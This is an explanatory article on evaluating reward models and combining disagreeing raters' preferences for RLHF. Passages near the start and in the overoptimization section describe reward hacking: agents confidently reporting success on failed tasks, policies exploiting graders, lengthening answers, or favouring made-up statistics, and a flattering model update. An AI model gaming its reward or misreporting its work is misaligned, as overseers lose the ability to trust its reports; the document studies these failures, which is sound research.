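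The judges passed failed attempts about three times as often as they rejected successful ones, and every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task. Qwen3-VL-30B caught only 1.5% of the failures among the hard cases. Changing which screenshots the judges saw moved their accuracy by less than half a point, but removing the agent's own account of its thoughts and actions lowered it by 7.2 points. Judges seem to rely heavily on what the agent writes, so they often pass a failed attempt when the agent confidently reports success.

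Training on these verdicts could therefore teach a policy to declare success. Asking several judges doesn't help much, because they tend to be wrong about the same attempts. A majority vote of the best three was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone.

### From accuracy to a better policy

Accuracy is useful to a developer mainly if it predicts how well a reward model works in practice. It is a good predictor for best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had a small open model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering maths, code, facts and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then picked the response it scored highest. The quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2.

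This is a strong result, but the two tasks are very similar. In both, the reward model chooses among a few responses from an ordinary language model that had not been optimized to score well with it. The 113 reward models also ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

Reward-model accuracy was a weaker predictor of performance in RLHF. Malik and colleagues trained the same small model with 17 of the reward models and tested the resulting policies on nine benchmarks. The starting model averaged 54.1. Reward models with very low accuracy produced worse policies, but those with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% all produced policies that averaged about 60.

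Some of the most accurate reward models barely improved the policy. These had started from a different base model than the policy, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of downloading the reward model.

Other studies also find that accuracy is an unreliable guide. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small models with 13 reward models each and found only weak correlations between accuracy and improvement. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes training with 17 reward models on prompts in several languages. Scores on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual test, explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while scores on a new test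 of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. Accuracy may predict more when the test covers the same skills as the final evaluation.

| Study | Reward models | Use | Link between accuracy and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | RLHF | Separates only the weakest reward models |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness* | 17 | RLHF | Explains under 10% of variation with the general test, over 60% with the cultural one |
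| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLHF | Correlation below 0.4, sometimes negative |

Two graders with similar scores can have opposite effects on the policy they train. *R-Align* describes training the same policy twice, once with Qwen3-14B as the grader and once with RRM-32B. The two graders had scored about equally well on three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On outside tests, the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B, so in that run it must have been earning reward for something other than better answers.

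In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to push the policy towards longer responses, while one with 72 billion kept response length much more stable and produced a better policy. Higher RewardBench scores didn't always mean better results, and how easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more.

### Errors that matter in training

Part of the explanation is that accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose the policy's average score is 0, and a reward model gives −1 to a terrible response and −2 to a merely bad one. This ranking mistake lowers the model's accuracy, but training will still discourage both responses because both scores are below average. A mistake about a response the policy almost never writes also does little harm.

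Shang and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of policy, that some reward-model mistakes help training. Suppose the best response deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one deserves 0.8, and all others deserve −1. If the policy writes the mediocre response far more often than the best one, training first makes the mediocre response dominant. The best response then becomes so rare that the policy may take an extremely long time to find it. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would avoid this problem.

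They saw a similar effect when a program did the grading. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once, one much easier for it than the other. When each constraint earned half the reward, the model sometimes learned only the easy one. When only satisfying both earned a reward, the model could learn both. The all-or-nothing reward isn't always better, since a model that never satisfies both constraints gets no signal to learn from.

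Shang and colleagues then adjusted the accuracy measure so that it ignores wrong orderings when all the worse responses score below the policy's average. This usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. These experiments used another reward model as a substitute for the true quality of responses, so the results may differ with human judges.

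Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues showed in 2025 that a policy learns slowly if the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes. Suppose one reward model scores three responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, while another scores them 0, 1 and 2. Both rank the responses correctly, but the policy would learn very slowly from the first. The spread also depends on the policy. A reward model that easily separates excellent answers from nonsense may give nearly equal scores to the responses of a policy that never writes nonsense. Razin and colleagues' result helps explain why a reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another.

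### Overoptimization

Accuracy tests also use a fixed set of responses, whereas training searches for the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one response in 1,000, for example because it contains a made-up statistic, and judges the rest perfectly. Its accuracy on ordinary responses would be close to 100%. Best-of-16 sampling would include an overrated response on about 1.6% of prompts, but best-of-8,192 would include one on more than 99.9% and select it every time. RLHF can go further and make such responses common.

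Researchers call this overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2022, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against those smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. They measured each policy's distance from its starting point by KL divergence, the average of the log ratio in the RLHF penalty. At first, the gold score rose with the square root of this distance. Then it levelled off or fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising.

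Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September 2026. In their model, the average improvement in true quality can be at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is how much the quality of responses varies, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The square root of a logarithm appears because choosing a response resembles picking the largest of many random numbers, and the largest of n such numbers grows very slowly with n.

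The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is small, the policy can't move far enough to use what the reward model has learned. Once K is large, the comparisons provide no more information, and moving further only exploits the reward model's mistakes. With more comparisons, a developer can let the policy move only slightly further. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by about 37%.

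Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, they increased N in best-of-N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest reward models, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the benefit of more comparisons clearly shrinks quickly, but it is unclear which of the two logarithmic curves is right. The pattern was similar when they added enough random noise to change a third of the labels.

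A developer can't use the rule to decide when to stop training. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a developer working with real people doesn't have, and nobody knows p for real prompts. The small reward model's score doesn't help, because it keeps rising after quality starts to fall. A developer has to collect new human ratings of the policy's latest responses during training and stop when the ratings no longer improve. Those ratings can reveal overoptimization only if the raters notice the faults the policy has learned to exploit.

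## How grades are combined when raters disagree

When raters disagree about an output, a developer needs a rule for combining their ratings into something a model can learn from. Each rule suits a particular cause of disagreement. A rule that corrects raters' mistakes can also erase a minority's values, so protecting those values may mean keeping some mistakes.

Suppose a chatbot has three possible answers to a question about pensions. Answer A is long and detailed, B is two sentences, and C is medium-length with a summary at the top. Of the people who ask, 60% want detail and 40% want a short answer. The table shows how much each group values each answer, from 0 to 1.

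| | A (long) | B (short) | C (medium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, 60% of people | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Group 2, 40% of people | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Average value | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Value to the worse-off group | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

If everyone picks the answer they value more, A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, and C beats B by the same margin. A wins without any rater making a mistake, even though C has a higher average value and both groups like it.

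### Majority vote, adjudication and dropping items

Majority vote works well against occasional slips. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

In adjudication, the raters discuss each dispute, or another person decides it. This takes more work than voting, but it allows a correct minority to prevail. For example, a rater who is the only one to notice a made-up statistic would lose a vote, but can show the others the evidence in a discussion.

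A third option is to treat disputed items as too hard and remove them, but this can discard most of the data. When Ali and colleagues had people score 1,761 responses to prompts about gender, the raters gave different scores to about 85% of them. Keeping only the unanimous ones would leave about 260.

Kraus and Kroll point out that all three methods assume each item has one true label. In the pensions example, majority vote labels A as better than C for everyone. An adjudicator would have to rule either that detail is better than brevity or that brevity is better. Dropping disputed items would remove all three comparisons, so the reward model would learn nothing about length from them.

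### Estimating accuracy and true labels together

Majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. The Dawid-Skene model, from 1979, estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together. It gives every rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often they choose each label when the true label is, say, "error" or "no error". The calculation usually starts from the majority labels and alternates between two steps:

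1. Use the current error rates to calculate how likely each label is to be the true one for each item. The probability of a label is proportional to how common it is, multiplied by the chance that each rater would give their actual verdict if it were true.
2. Use these probabilities to re-estimate how common each label is and how often each rater makes each kind of mistake.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

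Suppose three raters check whether an answer contains a factual error, and half of all answers contain one. Rater X is right 90% of the time, and Y and Z are right 60% of the time. X reports an error and the other two don't. The weight for "error" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the weight for "no error" is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The answer therefore has an 80% chance of containing an error, although most raters found none. In the second step, this item counts as 0.8 of a correct verdict for X and 0.2 for each of the others.

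*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model when at least three raters differ in reliability and their kappa is below 0.6. Some verified labels help anchor it. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which used two language models to classify code comments, describes starting the calculation from 400 human labels.

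*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that the model assumes raters' verdicts are independent once the true label is fixed. LLM judges often make the same mistakes, which violates this assumption. If Y and Z were judges with a shared bias, they would often agree with each other, and the model could overestimate their accuracy as a result and give their verdicts more weight than X's.

*AGORA* (2026) notes that, on a five-point scale, the Dawid-Skene model sorts outputs into five classes and needs 20 separate error probabilities for each rater. If quality is really continuous, the estimates settle on the closest approximation that five classes allow, and collecting more items doesn't remove the remaining error.

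The model does worst when raters have different values. In the pensions example, the two groups choose opposite answers in all three comparisons. Starting from the majority labels, the model would estimate that group 1 is almost always right and group 2 almost always wrong. It would then count a group 2 vote for B as further evidence for A. Data on which the groups agree would weaken this effect, but majority vote at least never counts a vote for one answer as evidence for the other.

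### Soft labels

A soft label records how the raters split, such as 0.6 for A and 0.4 for C, instead of a single winner. It suits borderline cases and vague requests, where a confident label would be misleading.

Soft labels change a reward model's confidence, but not always which answer it scores highest. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pensions votes scores A at 0.27, C at 0 and B at −0.27. A would also score highest with majority labels.

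Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that training can also magnify a small gap. With the RLHF penalty set at β = 0.05, the policy that earns the most reward multiplies the odds of A over C by exp(0.27 / 0.05), or more than 200. A 60–40 split among raters can therefore produce a policy that almost never writes C.

Recent experiments suggest that soft labels mainly change which items a model gets right. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes training models to find political arguments with an unstated step. Raters often disagreed about these implicit arguments, and majority vote tended to label them as no argument. With soft labels, the share of implicit arguments the model found rose from 60.8% to 70.6%. The two models also had different training objectives, so the labels may not explain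 the whole gain.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that models trained on soft labels matched the raters better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones. The models also treated more comments as contested than the raters had, and were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency method at detecting which comments would divide people.

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity more than majority vote did. The detail in each rating mattered too, as five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than yes-or-no ratings. However, the yes-or-no version left out neutral ratings, so it had less data as well as less detail.

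### Rewards with a variance

Distributional reward models, such as the one from Zhang and colleagues, give each answer a mean and a spread instead of a single score. In the pensions example, answer A would ideally have a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.49, and answer C would have a mean of 0.7 and a spread of 0. A developer could then subtract points for a wide spread.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data. Half the labels record which response was more helpful and half which was more harmless, but the models weren't told which was which. On jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. A model that predicts a range of scores for each response did so 13% of the time when the researchers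 compared responses by the bottom 1% of their ranges. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model's. This cautious scoring works well here because a response that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range of scores, which lowers the bottom of its range.

However, comparisons alone can't separate the mean from the spread. If scores follow bell curves, the predicted choice is

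P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where μ is a mean, σ is a spread and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' distributional model fixes the scale by also using how strongly raters preferred a response.

In May 2026, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, proposed another solution. They add two yes-or-no labels, or anchors, to each response: whether it clears a low bar, τ₁, and whether it clears a high bar, τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the chances of clearing them, and z₁ and z₂ are the points on a standard bell curve with those shares below them, then

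spread = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

mean = τ₁ + spread × z₁

Suppose the low bar is at 0 and the high bar is at 1. A response with an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 50% chance of clearing the high bar has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If its chance of clearing the low bar were only 69%, the mean would still be 1 but the spread would be 2.

Few datasets contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues had other models produce them. The table compares reward models built on the same 3-billion-parameter model and trained on two datasets, with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. RewardBench mostly tests for correct answers, and PPE's preference test uses people's choices.

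| Training method | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and variance | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance, with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Anchors clearly helped on RewardBench but made almost no difference in predicting people's choices, so much of the gain may come from DeepSeek's knowledge of what makes an answer good rather than from a better account of disagreement.

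The differences were larger when Fang and colleagues trained a small policy with reinforcement learning. Quality soon fell with the reward model trained on majority labels and with the unanchored variance model, but stayed stable with the anchored model. The first two models had done about as well as ordinary soft labels at picking the best of several responses, so the problem appeared only under the stronger pressure of reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues measured quality with a larger reward model, so people might have judged the results differently.

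### Why pooled comparisons follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained in the standard way on all raters' pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
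| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 60% | – | 50% |
| B | 40% | – | 40% | 40% |

The proof starts from the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, where each response's predicted share of wins, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual share. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so it also has a higher average. In the example, A's score gives it a 57% chance against C and a 63% chance against B, which average 60%.

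The result assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair and a separate score for each response. Real reward models use the same parameters to score all responses, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can score one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

Borda count does not pick C because a comparison doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another. With A instead of C, each person in group 1 is only 0.3 better off and each person in group 2 is 0.7 worse off, but everyone's vote counts the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. Most users save a few seconds of reading, but a poorer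 student may miss the chance to study.

No method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average value. But pooled training recovers the right order when disagreement behaves like random noise that affects every response in the same way. Pooling is therefore a sensible way to handle raters' slips.

When raters hesitate between options, how often they pick each one can also show how strongly they prefer it, but their choices show less of this as they choose more decisively. Suppose the pensions raters chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on how much they value each option. Group 1 would pick A over C only 57% of the time, because it values the two similarly, while group 2 would pick C over A 67% of the time. C would then win 52% of the votes against A and come first in the pooled ranking.

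*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) measures the worst-case loss by dividing the best achievable average value by the average value the policy delivers. Choosing A in the example gives 0.7 / 0.6, or about 1.17. If b measures how decisively raters choose, RLHF's ratio can reach about b even without the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, the ratio can grow exponentially or without limit. Nash learning, which trains a policy to win at least half its comparisons against any other policy, keeps the ratio to about b/2, and no method can guarantee a lower ratio. It would still choose A in the example, because A beats each of its rivals.

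### Other voting rules

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) proposes social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into one decision, as the basis for combining ratings. It provides alternatives to the Borda count and shows how each can go wrong. One alternative is the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win. A developer who takes a majority vote on every pair before training is using this rule. It ranks A first with two wins, C second with one and B last with none.

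The Borda count is sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose the policy also writes two clumsier versions of B, which everyone likes slightly less than the original. B's unanimous wins over these copies raise its average to 70%, while A's stays at 60%. The copies put B first, even though it has the lowest average value of the original answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though a developer then has to decide how to measure closeness.

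Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If group 2 pretended to prefer C to B, C would beat B unanimously, and C's Borda average would rise from 50% to 70%. C would then win, and group 2 would get an answer worth 0.7 to them instead of 0. Paid raters seldom have a reason to do this, but organised users who rate a public chatbot might.

Asking raters to mark every response as acceptable or not, as Chua and colleagues did, can avoid much of the problem. If people accept any answer they value at 0.5 or more, 60% accept A, 40% accept B and everyone accepts C. Raters have to answer an extra question, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that richer voting rules often need richer information.

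When each rater makes only one comparison, an even split could mean that raters have no strong preference or that two groups have strong, opposing ones. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough, under certain conditions, to identify the different types of rater and how common each is.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method meant to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. The method first sorts raters into groups using only their choices. Each rater joins the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, and each reward model then trains again on its group's data. These steps repeat until the groups settle. During policy training, the program finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. In the pensions example,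 this leads to C.

When GPT-4 played two groups of raters with opposing preferences, the results showed that the groups needed separate reward models. A single model trained on both groups in equal numbers was 66.8% accurate for one and 70.4% for the other. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

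In three tests, policies trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat the original model on an average of 57% of prompts by the smaller group's standards. Policies trained with a single reward model did so on 45% when the data was split ten to one and 53% when it was split evenly. Much of the benefit may therefore come from balanced data. The tests used GPT-4 as the judge and only 50 prompts each, and real people rarely divide into two such distinct groups.

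A deeper problem is that raters' comparisons alone can't put the groups' rewards on a common scale, so developers have to set one. Adding ten points to all of group 1's scores wouldn't change any predicted choice, but group 2 would then always have the lower reward, and the method would choose B.

Even with a perfect scale, helping the worst-off group is a moral choice. If group 1 grew to 99% of users, A would have an average value of 0.99, but the method would still select C for the sake of the remaining 1%. Many people would accept that if the minority risked losing a college education, but fewer would if the minority only disliked long answers.

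### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the developer openly decides whose views count. A model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would rate a new comment for toxicity. The developer then sets the makeup of a 12-person jury, for instance six women and six men. The program draws matching raters at random and averages their predicted ratings. It does this for 100 juries and reports the median of their averages.

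A jury for the pensions question might have seven seats for group 1 and five for group 2. C would win by 0.70 to 0.58 if the jurors' scores were averaged, but A would win by seven to five if they voted. Changing two seats would reverse the vote. The program can search for the smallest change in seats that reverses a decision, which shows how much the decision depends on who sits on the jury.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everyone. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given people's demographic groups but not their individual histories had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modelling individuals.

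Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data implied. Using these juries changed about 14% of the verdicts, mostly on comments that raters disagreed about.

An obvious objection is that whoever picks the jury can determine the verdict. A developer could leave out the people a comment targets, or choose jurors who share its prejudice. Gordon and colleagues reply that every dataset already has a jury, and that nobody deliberately chose theirs, which was 74% White. They want developers to publish their juries and let outsiders test others. This would make the choice of jurors visible but wouldn't settle who should have the final say.

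They also acknowledge that a company could blame an unpopular decision on the jury, but answer that the company remains responsible. Juries also need personal details, such as race or sexual orientation, which could leak. The dataset had only 54 conservative Hispanic men among more than 11,000 raters, and the program refuses to form a jury when a group has too few people. The jurors are predictions of real people, who never see the comment and can't object to the opinion the model gives them.

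Majority vote also involves choosing whose views count, because the choice of raters determines the majority. Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting raters as a survey would, with quotas for different groups and weights to correct any imbalance. If group 2 makes up 40% of users but only 20% of raters, each of its ratings should count double and each of group 1's should count 0.75. Quotas and weights require information that developers rarely publish. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found reporting on raters' backgrounds and training had almost stopped for major models after 2022.

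### Personalised reward models

If the chatbot can identify a user's group, it can give A to group 1 and B to group 2, which raises the average value to 1. But a user who gets the other group's answer receives a value of 0, so personalisation beats giving everyone C only if the chatbot identifies the group correctly more than 70% of the time.

Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that reward models still struggle with individual preferences. For one of them, *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four responses to the same request in different styles, then write prompts that each suit one of the responses. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. The best of 24 reward models chose the better-suited response in 70% of pairs, but picked the right one out of all four only 49% of the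 time. Because the prompts indicate what the user wants, the benchmark tests whether reward models can follow stated preferences, which should be easier than inferring them.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested preferences that the prompt doesn't state. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the particular user's criteria and one that avoided them. No reward model scored above 76% in any of the three subject areas. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, but it may have had an advantage in judging its own writing.

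The main test gave the models no information about the user, so the 76% isn't a limit on how well personalisation can work. The models could beat chance only because one person's preferences overlap with most people's, and because people rated the rejected responses slightly less helpful in general. Specially trained models are a fairer test of personalisation, and they scored only between 49% and 68%. However, some of those methods need several questions per user, and the dataset has only one.

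Thin data is also a problem in practice, since most users rate few answers. The usual approach is to fill the gaps with ratings from similar people, as film recommendation systems and jury learning do. This works for common tastes but can put someone with unusual tastes in the wrong group.

Flattery is a more serious objection to personal rewards. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed how user approval can push a model towards flattery, and personal rewards could do this separately for each user. One remedy is to personalise length, tone and level of detail while grading facts by the same standard for everyone, which would protect the pension figures in all three answers. It would help less with emotional support, where taking the user's side in a quarrel is partly a matter of style.

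### Which method suits which cause

| Cause of disagreement | How to recognise it | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and misreadings | Raters change their verdict when they see the mistake | Majority vote, or adjudication if errors are costly |
| Unequal skill | Some raters match verified labels far more often | Dawid-Skene, anchored by verified labels |
| A vague request or borderline case | Splits don't depend on who the raters are | Soft labels, or a reward with a variance |
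| Different tastes or needs | The same people disagree in the same way on many items | Personalised rewards if the user's wishes are known, otherwise a widely acceptable answer |
| Conflicting values and one decision for everyone | The same people disagree, and the model can't give each their own answer | A published jury or voting rule |
| No settled preference | Raters change their verdict when asked again | Discount the ratings before combining them |

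A single answer may need several of these methods. If raters disagree about a reply to someone with back pain, a pharmacist can adjudicate the painkiller dose. If the evidence is mixed on whether the symptoms justify a scan, soft labels suit that dispute. The patient's preferences can decide how long the explanation should be. One overall preference label would combine all three disputes, so no method could treat each one correctly.
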